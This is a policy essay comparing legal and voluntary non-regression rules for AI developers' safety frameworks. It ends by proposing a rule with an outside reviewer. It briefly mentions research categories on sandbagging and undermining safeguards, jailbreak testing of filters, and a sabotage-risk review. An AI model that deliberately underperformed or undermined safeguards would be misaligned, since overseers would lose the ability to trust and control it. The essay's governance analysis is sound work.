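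In June 2026 xAI also dropped a numerical limit on dishonesty. Its models had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. xAI replaced this limit with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The old limit was extremely lax, but outsiders could check it, whereas no test can show whether a model meets the new criteria.

xAI tightened 23 commitments over the same period. Without a list of changes, readers have to find those improvements for themselves too, so xAI gets little credit for them.

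### What a strict non-regression rule would have blocked

Each of the twelve traced revisions loosened at least one commitment, so a strict measure-level rule would have blocked part of each, including Meta's revision, which made 57 additions, and Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision. The developers could still have made the additions, but not the cuts.

| Change | Blocked by a strict rule? | What the answer depends on |
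|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds its competitor clause | Yes, if the rule protects the text | If it protects safeguards in use, nothing falls until OpenAI invokes the clause |
| OpenAI drops its commitment to outside access | Probably | Whether a "beta" framework counts as a baseline |
| Google DeepMind drops "2x" and "2020–2024" | Unclear | How much acceleration is "substantial", and which years are "historical" |
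| Google DeepMind "may" update safety cases | Yes | Little, if the rule protects the text |
| xAI drops outside testing of safeguards | Only if drafts count | Whether the baseline is the February draft or the first final version |
| Meta may deploy "high" risk models with safeguards | Unclear | Whether the rule protects the measure or the outcome |
| Microsoft reviews its framework less often | Yes, if the rule protects the text | If practice is the baseline, how often Microsoft really held reviews |

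Meta changed its measure for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and announced the change. This sounds like the most alarming of the revisions, but under an outcome-level rule Meta could argue that the protection is the same. Under the old version, staff also had to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one forbids release until safeguards have done so.

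The baseline can also change without a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file containing version 1.1 with a different text under the same number. The new text narrowed the framework's scope by excluding models that only match the most capable ones. A one-way rule would therefore need a dated copy of every published text, not just of each numbered version.

Drafts create a similar loophole. OpenAI's first framework was a beta and xAI's was a draft, and both companies loosened many commitments in the next version. A rule that applied only to final versions would have allowed these changes, and it would give developers a reason to keep calling their frameworks drafts. Applying the rule to drafts too would close the loophole, but companies might then publish less ambitious drafts, or none at all.

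## Duties on AI developers to keep or raise their safety standards

California allows an AI developer to weaken its safety framework as long as it publishes the new text and its reason for the change within thirty days. New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice goes further and requires signatories to keep their frameworks up with the state of the art, whatever they promised before. Anthropic has set itself safety goals with target dates, and by October 2026 it had met several, postponed one and retired another.

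| Duty | Status in December 2026 | What a developer must do if it weakens a commitment | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish the change and a justification | Duty to explain |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish the change and a justification | Duty to explain |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Tell the regulator how and why, and stay at the state of the art | Moving minimum, with a duty to explain |
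| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Publish its reasons | Duty to explain |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Nothing | None |
| Anthropic's Roadmap | Voluntary | Publish the change, and try not to lower a goal just because it cannot meet it | Weak non-regression and weak progression |
| Anthropic's rule on Risk Reports | Voluntary | Report the change, and try to keep risk from rising significantly | Weak non-regression, based on practice |
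| Anthropic's matching promise | Voluntary | Nothing, but it must try to improve when a rival does better | Progression triggered by rivals |

None of these is an automatic ratchet.

### California and New York

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* applies to companies that develop the most capable AI models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification for the change within thirty days.

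The duty to comply gives a framework some legal force. A developer that promises outside tests before each release breaks the law if it skips them without first amending that promise. But it needs nobody's permission to amend it, and the law doesn't list which reasons are acceptable. The law also treats tightening and loosening a framework alike, so it isn't really a one-way rule.

The law does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so developers decide in the first instance which changes to report. Under the thirty-day deadline, a developer could also loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model under the looser rules on 2 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. It is unclear whether the old text would still bind it in the meantime. Anthropic has made a stricter commitment in its own policy to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to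 record the differences.

It is also unclear which document the law protects. Anthropic notes in its policy that it uses separate compliance frameworks to address the specific definitions in laws such as SB 53. A company could therefore keep an ambitious voluntary policy alongside a narrower legal document, and owe the state a justification only when it changes the narrower one. A company has the most reason to under-pledge in the legal document, because it can be fined for breaking it.

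An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature described its aim as "more transparency" and accepted that safety would depend partly on the care developers take.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* repeats California's thirty-day rule almost word for word. However, New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. A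 detailed framework is easier to compare with its successor, but it also contains more commitments that the developer may later regret. The attorney general will be able to seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These amounts are a tenth of those in the earlier version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* in the New York State Senate. The bill would have a state office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. A developer could not amend its framework to fall below those standards, but the office could lower them.

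### Whether a duty to justify discourages weakening

A presumption against weakening standards works only if someone can reject bad reasons for weakening them. French judges annulled the exemption for small lakes because the minister could not show that it was harmless. But in California, a developer complies if it publishes its justification on time, even if the justification is poor.

The closest the law comes to testing a developer's stated reasons is its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that said it had dropped outside testing because its rivals don't do any would probably not violate the ban, because the statement would be true. A developer that gave scientific reasons, when its internal emails showed that the real reason was the release date, might be found in violation if the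 attorney general obtained the emails.

That leaves public criticism as the main restraint. The UN's experience with social rights suggests that requiring reasons achieves little when nobody examines them promptly. Developers may also redact passages to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why. A redacted passage could easily contain a weakened promise about guarding model weights.

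California's attorney general enforces the law through civil cases, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but appears to have brought none over a weakened framework by early December 2026. New York cannot bring cases until its law takes effect, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. Less than a year without cases is weak evidence that developers are complying, especially as Zhu found that developers' own accounts do not fully identify most changes.

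### Seoul and the White House

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. They expected to revise their approaches as the science developed, and promised to publish the changes and their reasons, but set no deadline for doing so. Because each company sets its own thresholds, it can raise one that a model is about to cross and still keep its promise.

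The companies also committed to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk, but this commitment is so vague that almost any spending on safety would satisfy it.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring their models, having an internal team check the monitoring, bringing in an independent auditor or evaluator, and having an independent board committee oversee it all (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

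Judging by the near-complete account in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the accord contains nothing about companies later weakening their controls. It sets no baseline and doesn't require a company to give notice or reasons when it changes its controls. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models become more capable, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law one day.

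The audits would not necessarily reveal that a company had loosened its controls either, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides how they are intended to operate. Suppose a company has two people review every suspicious request and then cuts this to one. If that one person does the job properly, the internal team, the auditor and the board committee can all truthfully report that the control works.

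Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Most constitutions are hard to amend, but a company could abandon a layer of the accord without telling anyone. If the change became public, the company would risk embarrassment because its leader signed the accord beside the president. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start".

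### The European code's moving minimum

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and signing the code of practice is one way to show compliance. Signatories promise to have a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and to assess it at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate. Each update needs a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. The signatory sends the full text of the update to the AI Office, its EU supervisor, within five business days, though the public may get only a summary.

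Under this duty, the AI Office compares a developer's framework with the state of the art rather than with the developer's previous version. Suppose the state of the art scores 6 on a scale of strictness. A developer at 4 has to improve, but a developer at 8 may drop to 6 if it explains why. The code therefore imposes a progression duty on companies that lag behind, but does little to stop the most careful company from weakening measures that exceed the state of the art.

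The leader has less freedom if the AI Office treats the leader's practice as the state of the art. The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. One company's safeguard could therefore qualify as state of the art before other companies adopt it.

The definition also matters if the whole industry becomes less careful. A standard based on what most companies do would then fall, but one based on what researchers know how to do would not. The second standard could still fall if researchers showed that a safeguard doesn't work, but that would be a good reason to lower it. Its weakness is that officials have to decide where the forefront of that knowledge lies, and companies know more about this than officials do.

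### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's policy requires the company to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which gives each goal a target date and logs every change (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz does not object in principle to non-binding goals alongside hard commitments, but doubts that the policy still contains any meaningful commitments about releasing models.

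When Anthropic meets a goal, it has to set a new one, though the new goal need not be harder. It may also change its goals, but it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Non-regression rules usually do excuse inability, so a government can justify cutting social spending by a lack of money. Anthropic may still lower a goal because it has changed its mind about it. The company wants its goals to make departments cooperate on difficult work, and the goals wouldn't have that effect if difficulty were an excuse for lowering them. A change of mind is easy to confuse with inability, because people who have fallen behind on a goal often come to think it matters less.

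The archive of former goals, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), shows how this has worked so far.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks as well as outside hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Study what working under extreme security would involve | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly" met |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
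| Report on how long to keep customers' data, then consider a new goal | 1 April 2026 | Report finished on 29 March; no new goal |
| Check that training follows Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |

The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. In February Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could match everyone in its bounty programme. It tested its automated system on eight questions about biological weapons against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic set and graded the test itself, but the goal was specific enough that a failure would have been visible.

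The postponed goal was to list the components needed for extreme security and estimate their cost. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that staff could work on broader security improvements. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. The delay complied with the Roadmap because Anthropic was choosing between two goals. A strict reader might object that a company without the staff for both is unable to execute. The choice was probably sensible, and Anthropic announced it in advance. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, so its doubts in May may have been too pessimistic.

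Retiring the Constitution goal was a clearer retreat. The Constitution describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic had promised to check samples of its training data against it, and to thoroughly test its own arguments that the models are well behaved. It stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That looks like a sound correction, and an automatic ratchet would have prevented it. But Anthropic also tested its arguments less extensively than it had intended and gave no reason, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed its mind or ran out of time. Alignment, one of the Roadmap's four areas, now has no dated goal of its own.

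### Practice as a baseline

Once Anthropic meets a goal, it removes the goal from the Roadmap, and the Roadmap no longer obliges it to keep up the work. A rule about its Risk Reports partly fills this gap. If a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

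This is the closest thing in the table to a non-regression rule for what a developer does. Anthropic can still drop a safeguard and then report it, so the rule isn't an automatic ratchet. The public may wait up to six months for that report, and a vague description leaves more room for change than a precise one. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

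### Matching a rival's safeguards

Anthropic promises to match a competitor's better safeguard only if it has strong evidence that the competitor has put the safeguard in place and that it reduces one of Anthropic's priority risks significantly more than Anthropic's own equivalent does. Anthropic must also be able to do the same at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match or beat the competitor, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Anthropic makes a stricter promise for when every competitor at the frontier has strong safeguards. It will then delay until it can match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction.

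Anthropic's promise to match a rival's safeguards does not apply if the rival keeps its methods secret, because Anthropic then has no strong evidence of them. It also does not apply if a safeguard costs the rival $50 million but would cost Anthropic $100 million. The promise will therefore mostly cover safeguards that are public and fairly cheap, many of which Anthropic would probably have copied anyway.

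### Who gains from showing a new safeguard

Under both the European code and the matching promise, one developer's good practice can raise the standard another must meet. This may spread good safeguards, or it may lead the company with the best safeguards to hide them, as in the ratchet effect. Which happens depends partly on how a safeguard affects sales.

Two hypothetical safeguards each cost $10 million a year to run. One stops hackers from hijacking a customer's AI agent, which business customers like. The other strictly filters dangerous requests, but it also blocks some harmless ones and annoys people.

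| | Hijacking protection | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Losses the developer avoids | $8 million | $12 million |
| Effect on sales if no rival has the safeguard | +$5 million | −$5 million |
| Yearly result if no rival has it | +$3 million | −$3 million |
| Yearly result if every rival has it | −$2 million | +$2 million |

A developer would build the hijacking protection if it could keep the advantage, but not if a regulator would soon require every rival to copy it. The filter is worth building only if rivals have to build it too, so the developer has a reason to publish it and press the regulator to require it.

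Many safeguards against catastrophic risk probably resemble the filter, since few customers will pay extra to make a pandemic less likely. A state-of-the-art duty may therefore discourage openness less than the experience of Soviet factories suggests. But the regulator has to act quickly. If rivals take a year to adopt the filter, the developer loses $3 million in that year and needs another year and a half to earn it back. Until they adopt it, rivals also gain the customers the filter annoyed, which gives them a reason to argue that a filter used by only one company is not yet the state of the art.

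## What the cases share, where they differ, and what rule would fit AI developers

One-way rules have restrained governments most where an outside judge could cancel a weaker rule, and least where a government only had to explain why it weakened one. The strictest rules have also tended to gain exceptions. A rule for AI developers should probably be strict about safeguards that already protect a model and more flexible about promises for future models. The table compares the main cases and adds two American rules, on nuclear plants and water pollution.

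| Case | What it protects | Baseline | Exceptions | Judge | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Environmental protection in regulations | Text in force just before | Proof of no harm, or equivalent protection | Conseil d'État | Annulment |
| Belgium | Protection under Article 23, in statutes too | Law in force just before | Small cuts; reasonable justification | Constitutional Court, Council of State | Annulment |
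| UN social rights covenant | Social rights, in law and in fact | Earlier level, loosely defined | Full justification | Committee of experts | Criticism |
| Paris Agreement | Ambition of national pledges | Pledge in force | None written, but a country may leave | No international body | None |
| USMCA labour chapter | Labour laws and their enforcement | Existing laws | No effect on trade or investment | Panel | Loss of trade benefits |
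| EU–UK agreement | Overall protection in each area | Level at the end of 2020 | No effect on trade or investment | Panel of experts | Compensation or loss of trade benefits |
| NAFTA and CPTPP ratchet | Openness to foreign companies | Law just before the change | Sectors on the second list | Arbitrators | Compensation |
| US nuclear plants | Operators' own safety plans | Plan as last amended | Prior approval | Regulator | Operator must keep the old plan |
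| US water permits | Limits on discharges | Previous permit | Listed in the statute | Courts | Court can overturn the permit |
| Anthropic's "maintain or improve" clause | Protection against misuse and theft | Its ASL-3 protections | Equally robust replacement | Anthropic | None fixed |

### What tends to happen to one-way rules

The French statute requires constant improvement, but judges let a minister lower protection after showing that nothing is lost. The American Clean Water Act forbids regulators to renew a pollution permit with looser limits. According to Mitchell Williams' *Clean Water Act Federal Appellate Court Addresses Anti-Backsliding Issue*, the ban has exceptions, which a safety clause limits. The EPA, the federal environmental regulator, warns in a manual that permit writers need to know both the statute and the regulations to tell which exceptions apply.

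The trade ratchet has no test for allowing reversals, so governments exempt whole sectors before they sign. A strict rule seems to remove less flexibility than it moves to an earlier stage. Exceptions that a government has to apply for are usually better, because outsiders can see each one and argue about it. *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections* gives another reason to include them, which is that strict treaty clauses can make states liable for legitimate and reasonable changes to their environmental laws.

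Exceptions can still be narrow. In Hungary, the Constitutional Court first compares the old and new guarantees. According to Sulyok (2023), if protection has weakened, only competing human rights or constitutional goals can justify the change. Simplifying bureaucracy is not a valid justification, although governments often cite it. A rule for AI developers could similarly exclude cost and convenience as justifications.

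Most of the disputes have been about the baseline or what counts as a reduction. Brussels argued that a car ban nobody had enforced was not part of the existing protection, and Brazil kept its percentage target but raised the emissions figure the percentage applied to. Anyone drafting a rule for AI should expect similar arguments and settle as many as possible in the text.

There is fairly good evidence that an outside judge matters. French and Belgian judges have annulled rules that weakened existing protections, whereas the UN committee on social rights seldom raised backward steps. The comparison is imperfect, because countries that give judges this power may also have governments more willing to obey them.

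The people who make a one-way rule can usually undo it or leave. The French Parliament passes another statute, the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and Anthropic's board replaced the company's commitment to pause. But an AI developer could not repeal a rule that a legislature had imposed. The democratic objection to such a rule is also weaker, because a company's board does not represent voters and the legislature could still change the rule. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal AI law to be mainly a floor that states may exceed, which would make it a one-way rule for the states as well.

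### The nearest precedent: nuclear plants

American nuclear operators write their own safety plans, much as AI developers do, but can't freely weaken them. The federal regulation in eCFR's *§ 53.1565 Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* lets an operator change its quality assurance plan without prior approval if the change "does not reduce the commitments" that the regulator accepted. For any other change, the operator must send the regulator the altered pages, the reason, and an argument that the plan still meets the required standard, then wait for approval. If the regulator doesn't respond within 60 days, the change counts as accepted.

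The regulation also lists changes that do not count as reductions, so operators do not have to seek approval for trivial edits. An operator may adopt a newer standard that the regulator has approved, or delete text that repeats a standard it already follows. It may also reorganise its quality staff if they remain independent enough of cost and schedule pressures.

Emergency plans have a different test. The operator needs approval for any change that would reduce its ability to perform an emergency function, such as warning residents. If it thinks a change would not reduce that ability, it must keep an analysis showing why and report the change within 30 days.

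That definition took a long time to settle. An older version of the rule forbade operators to "decrease the effectiveness" of their plans but didn't define the phrase. The regulator issued guidance in 1998 and 2005, and NRC (2009) clarified the phrase again. The industry's trade association, NEI, complained in *Emergency Plan Change Process* (2005) that operators had come to think they needed approval for any change and so proposed fewer, although most changes were improvements. NEI wanted fewer approvals, so its account is not neutral. But a rule against loosening could plausibly discourage tightening too if companies can't tell which changes need permission.

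Nuclear regulation is an imperfect template. Operators cannot run a plant without a licence, and reactors change far more slowly than AI models. A plan for an existing reactor also describes equipment that engineers can inspect, while much of a safety framework concerns models that nobody has built yet.

### Protecting measures or protecting results

*Non-Regression and Progression*, from the UN-backed legal database InforMEA, gives a definition of non-regression that covers both environmental law and "existing levels of environmental protection". Either can change without the other, so it matters whether a rule applies to measures or to outcomes.

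Individual measures are easier to check, but a rule applied to each measure can miss a loss that none of them captures. LexBlog describes a case in which an environmental group, NWEA, objected to a renewed American water permit from which the regulator had deleted an open-ended duty on the condition of the water receiving the discharge. The appeals court found no backsliding because the limits on the discharge itself had not become looser.

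Measures of different kinds are also hard to compare. In the case described in Hall Approved's *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA*, a landowner challenged a permit that dropped limits on the concentration of pollutants, which control how much each litre may contain, and raised the limit on the total mass of nitrogen. The landowner considered both changes backsliding, but the court rejected the challenge, according to *Rio Hondo Land & Cattle Co., L.P. v. U.S. E.P.A*.

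Outcome-level rules can permit too much. Britain has legislated to replace some environmental assessments with Environmental Outcomes Reports. IES (2025), a British body of environmental scientists, says this weakens protection because developers could be assessed against national objectives instead of fully studying their own site. A project might then destroy a valuable meadow while the country remained on track to meet its objectives.

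For AI developers, a one-way rule could protect safeguards now in place, promises about future safeguards, or the level of risk.

Safeguards already in place are the easiest to protect. If a developer has a filter that blocks requests about biological weapons, an auditor can attack it before and after a change and compare the results. But the developer may have to keep a poor safeguard just because it chose that one first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stopped listing specific controls for future models because the company had found such lists "overly rigid".

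If a developer deletes a promise about future safeguards, an auditor can see the deletion but can't measure how much protection was lost, since the model and the safeguard may not exist yet. The developer has also had less chance to learn whether it could keep the promise. There is a good case for letting it correct such promises, as long as it doesn't wait until they are about to apply.

The level of risk is what ultimately matters, and a rule that ignored it would miss some serious regressions. Suppose people make 10,000 dangerous requests a year and a filter stops 99 percent, so 100 get through. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.01 a year. If a more capable model gives better answers and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, the expected number with the same filter is 0.1 a year. The filter would have to stop 99.9 percent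 of dangerous requests to keep the risk where it was.

This can happen without any change to the developer's framework. Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content. That baseline prevents the filters from getting worse, but it does not rise as the model behind them becomes more dangerous. Anthropic also says it cannot guarantee that its protections will always meet its own recommended standard against attackers who keep adapting.

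Yet a rule about risk would be very hard to enforce. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, unknown misalignment, meaning harmful goals that show up across many situations. If they did, the report considers it "somewhat likely" that Anthropic could avert catastrophic harm. One reader might read these phrases as 1 percent and 75 percent, which leaves a 0.25 percent chance that such misalignment exists and nothing averts the harm. Another might choose 5 percent and 55 percent, which leaves 2.25 percent, nine times as much. So the risk could double without making either statement clearly false.

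The nuclear rule for emergency plans suggests a compromise, which is to protect how well each safeguard does its job. An auditor can measure the share of attacks a filter stops without estimating the chance of a pandemic, and the developer can redesign the filter if the new version works as well. This still would not account for more dangerous models, so capability thresholds have to require stronger safeguards as models improve.

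### A candidate rule

The following rule combines parts of the cases above. No legislature or company has adopted it. It assumes that a legislature imposes it on all leading developers.

1. A developer must keep every safeguard that its framework requires and that protects a model now in use. The safeguard must work as well as before against current attacks, including on any equally or more capable successor. Trials that the developer registers in advance are exempt for up to a year.
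2. A developer may weaken a promise about future safeguards if it gives six months' notice and shows that the promise was mistaken or that keeping it would increase overall risk. Cost and delay are not sufficient reasons.
3. A developer may replace or drop a safeguard if it shows that protection against the same threat will be at least as good.
4. A developer must list every change to a commitment, with the old text, the new text, the direction and the reason. This includes commitments that it moves to another document.
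5. An outside reviewer, whom the developer does not choose, must decide before a change takes effect whether it loosens anything and whether the evidence is sufficient. The baseline is the last text the reviewer accepted.

With that baseline, a change the developer failed to mention would never become the new starting point. The reviewer would need a deadline, perhaps 30 days. If the reviewer didn't respond by then, a change to a future promise could count as approved, as changes to nuclear quality plans do, but a cut to a safeguard that is protecting a model would still need explicit approval.

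### Four changes under the rule

| Change | Strict rule on every measure | Rule on overall risk | Candidate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop an uninformative evaluation | Forbidden | Permitted if estimated risk stays level | Permitted if no decision depends on it |
| Replace a safeguard with a better one | Forbidden, because the old one goes | Permitted | Permitted after a comparison |
| Lower security because a rival did | Forbidden | Open to argument | Forbidden for security in place; possible for a future promise |
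| Remove one risk category and add another | Removal forbidden | Open to argument | Reviewer judges the removal separately |

An evaluation is useful only if some result would change what the developer does. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the company's quick tests of biological knowledge, so another pass was little evidence of how dangerous a model was. If the developer applies full safeguards whatever the result, it can drop such a test without reducing protection. But if it drops the test and later argues that there is no evidence of danger, it has loosened its framework. The reviewer could prevent this by approving the change on condition that the developer treats future models as if they had passed.

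OpenAI's 2025 revision, which dropped the two lowest of its four capability levels, Low and Medium, is a harder example. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay, grants that those levels could be called non-functional, since every model would be at least Low and everyone accepted the release of Medium models, but it still defends them. A Medium result might, for instance, have warned staff that a model was approaching the next level. Under the candidate rule, OpenAI could drop the levels if it showed that nobody had used them as an early warning, or if it kept another one.

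A developer that wants to replace a safeguard might offer evidence like Anthropic's comparison of its automated jailbreak finder with outside bounty hunters. Anthropic ran the comparison on bounties for its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. If it wanted to close the bounty programme because its own system had done better, the results would support closing only the part that covers those filters. They wouldn't show that the system can find ways around a chemical weapons filter. The reviewer should also choose some of the attacks, because a developer could otherwise pick the ones its new safeguard handles best.

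The most contentious case is that of a careless rival. Fortune (2025) reported that criticism focused in part on OpenAI's competitor clause, which lets the company lower its safeguards under certain conditions. The candidate rule would not allow this for security already in place, because weakening it leaves a developer less secure than before, even if a rival's security is also weak.

Suppose a rival has a 50 percent chance of having a model stolen this year, and a careful developer has a 10 percent chance of losing an equally dangerous one. If the two risks are independent, the chance that thieves get at least one model is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55 percent. If the careful developer relaxes its security until its own risk is 30 percent, the total rises to 65 percent. Without the rival, the same change would have added 20 points instead of 10. The rival's carelessness therefore halves the harm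 from relaxing security, but the harm is still large.

A future promise is different, because keeping it might require a developer to stop while careless companies continue. The developer could ask the reviewer to release it from the promise by arguing that stopping would increase overall risk. It would have to support this with evidence about its rivals and about what it would do if released, not just general statements about a race.

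OpenAI also made the fourth kind of change in 2025, when it removed persuasion from its framework and added research categories that included sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming) and undermining safeguards. The additions were valuable, but they offered no protection against a model that manipulates voters. A French court would probably have agreed, since it wants a substitute to protect the same thing as the original.

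OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its guidelines for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The reviewer would ask whether these measures did the same job as the old tests, which, according to Fortune, changed from mandatory to voluntary. Without evidence that they did, OpenAI would have to keep testing for persuasion but could still add its new categories.

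OpenAI later covered a related risk, harmful manipulation, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal rules such as the EU's. According to the critical essay, the 2025 revision also removed the explicit category of "unknown unknowns". A reviewer who compared only specific safeguards might not count that removal as a loss, much as the court in the water case did not count the deletion of an open-ended duty as backsliding. The list of changes would therefore have to cover general duties as well.

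### Would developers promise or do less?

A one-way rule would probably make AI developers somewhat warier of making safety commitments, mainly because they couldn't weaken existing safeguards. American companies already face a similar incentive with water permits. *Antibacksliding*, a legal article on the Clean Water Act, compares a permit to a contract and advises holders to be increasingly wary of the limits they agree to. This is evidence of what lawyers recommend, but not of how many companies follow the advice.

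The more forgiving treatment of future promises should lead developers to start with higher pledges. In the earlier worked example, the right level was 8, and a developer that could never lower its pledge started at 6.67. If it expected the reviewer to approve four in five sound corrections, it would start at about 7.6, assuming no commercial pressure. A developer that distrusted the reviewer would start lower.

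The floor covers only safeguards that the framework requires, so the rule is not an automatic ratchet. A developer could adopt an extra safeguard and later drop it, so it would have little reason to avoid trying one. The exemption for registered trials would reduce the remaining risk that the rule deters developers from testing safeguards within their frameworks.

But a developer could also keep its best safeguards out of the framework permanently. OpenAI says its voluntary framework may go beyond its legal duties, and the monitoring it introduced in 2026 began outside that framework. Companies would probably keep their legal document short if the one-way rule covered only that, and they might shorten the voluntary one too if it covered both. No clause about later changes can solve this, so the law would also need to specify what every framework must contain. That minimum would limit under-pledging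 more reliably than urging companies to be ambitious.

Developers might also weaken their frameworks before the rule took effect. To discourage this, a legislature could base the first baseline on the frameworks in force when the bill is introduced, instead of those in force when the law starts. But then even a bill that never passed might lead developers to delay sensible revisions.

### Objections to the clauses

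Critics of the floor could point to Karnofsky's complaint in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work. A security team that must keep one defence at full strength may have nobody left for a more urgent threat. Because the floor protects what a safeguard does, the team could switch to a method that takes less work, but it could not weaken protection against one threat to strengthen it against another. This is a real drawback, and a reason to limit the floor to the few safeguards that matter most against catastrophe and leave out routine procedures.

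The clause on future promises may be too generous, because the developer holds most of the evidence and can nearly always find a scientific reason for what it wants. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would help, as a similar burden did in the lakes case, which the French minister lost for lack of evidence. Six months' notice would prevent some of the last-minute changes that Greenblatt objects to. A total ban on weakening promises might only preserve ones that nobody would keep, which was Williams and Freund's worry about Anthropic's commitment to pause.

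Substitution depends on testing whether the new safeguard protects as well as the old one, and tests can mislead. A new filter might stop more known attacks than the old one but be weaker against methods that nobody has invented yet. Running both filters together for a few months would reveal some of these weaknesses, and the developer could restore the old filter if the new one failed. Some surprises would still be possible, but they would also be possible if the developer kept the old filter, since attackers have had longer to study it.

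A developer could comply with the listing requirement by burying one important cut among hundreds of trivial edits. Zhu warns of a similar problem with redlines, which are marked-up copies showing every edit. One redline that Zhu traced in full marked all five material changes, including two that the developer's own prose hadn't identified, but it didn't show whether two of the five loosened or tightened a commitment. The developer therefore has to identify in the list which changes loosen a commitment, and the reviewer has to check for omissions. Developers may also worry about revealing security weaknesses, so the public list could describe a sensitive change in general terms while the reviewer sees the full text.

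The most serious doubts are about the reviewer. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for outside review of its risk reports, and describes its own practice as an experiment. A reviewer who depends on developers for access or income may hesitate to refuse them, and an overly cautious reviewer could delay urgent improvements.

Some of the necessary practice already exists. METR (2026) examined an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6, and assessed the company's redactions. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's policy also excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company.

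But unlike METR, which commented on a report, this reviewer could stop a change. A public body should therefore appoint the reviewer and pay it from a levy on all leading developers, so that no single company could end the arrangement after a decision it disliked. Changes that tighten a framework should take effect immediately and be reviewed afterwards. The reviewer could then spend its limited time on changes that weaken a framework, and developers would not have to wait for permission to make their models safer.
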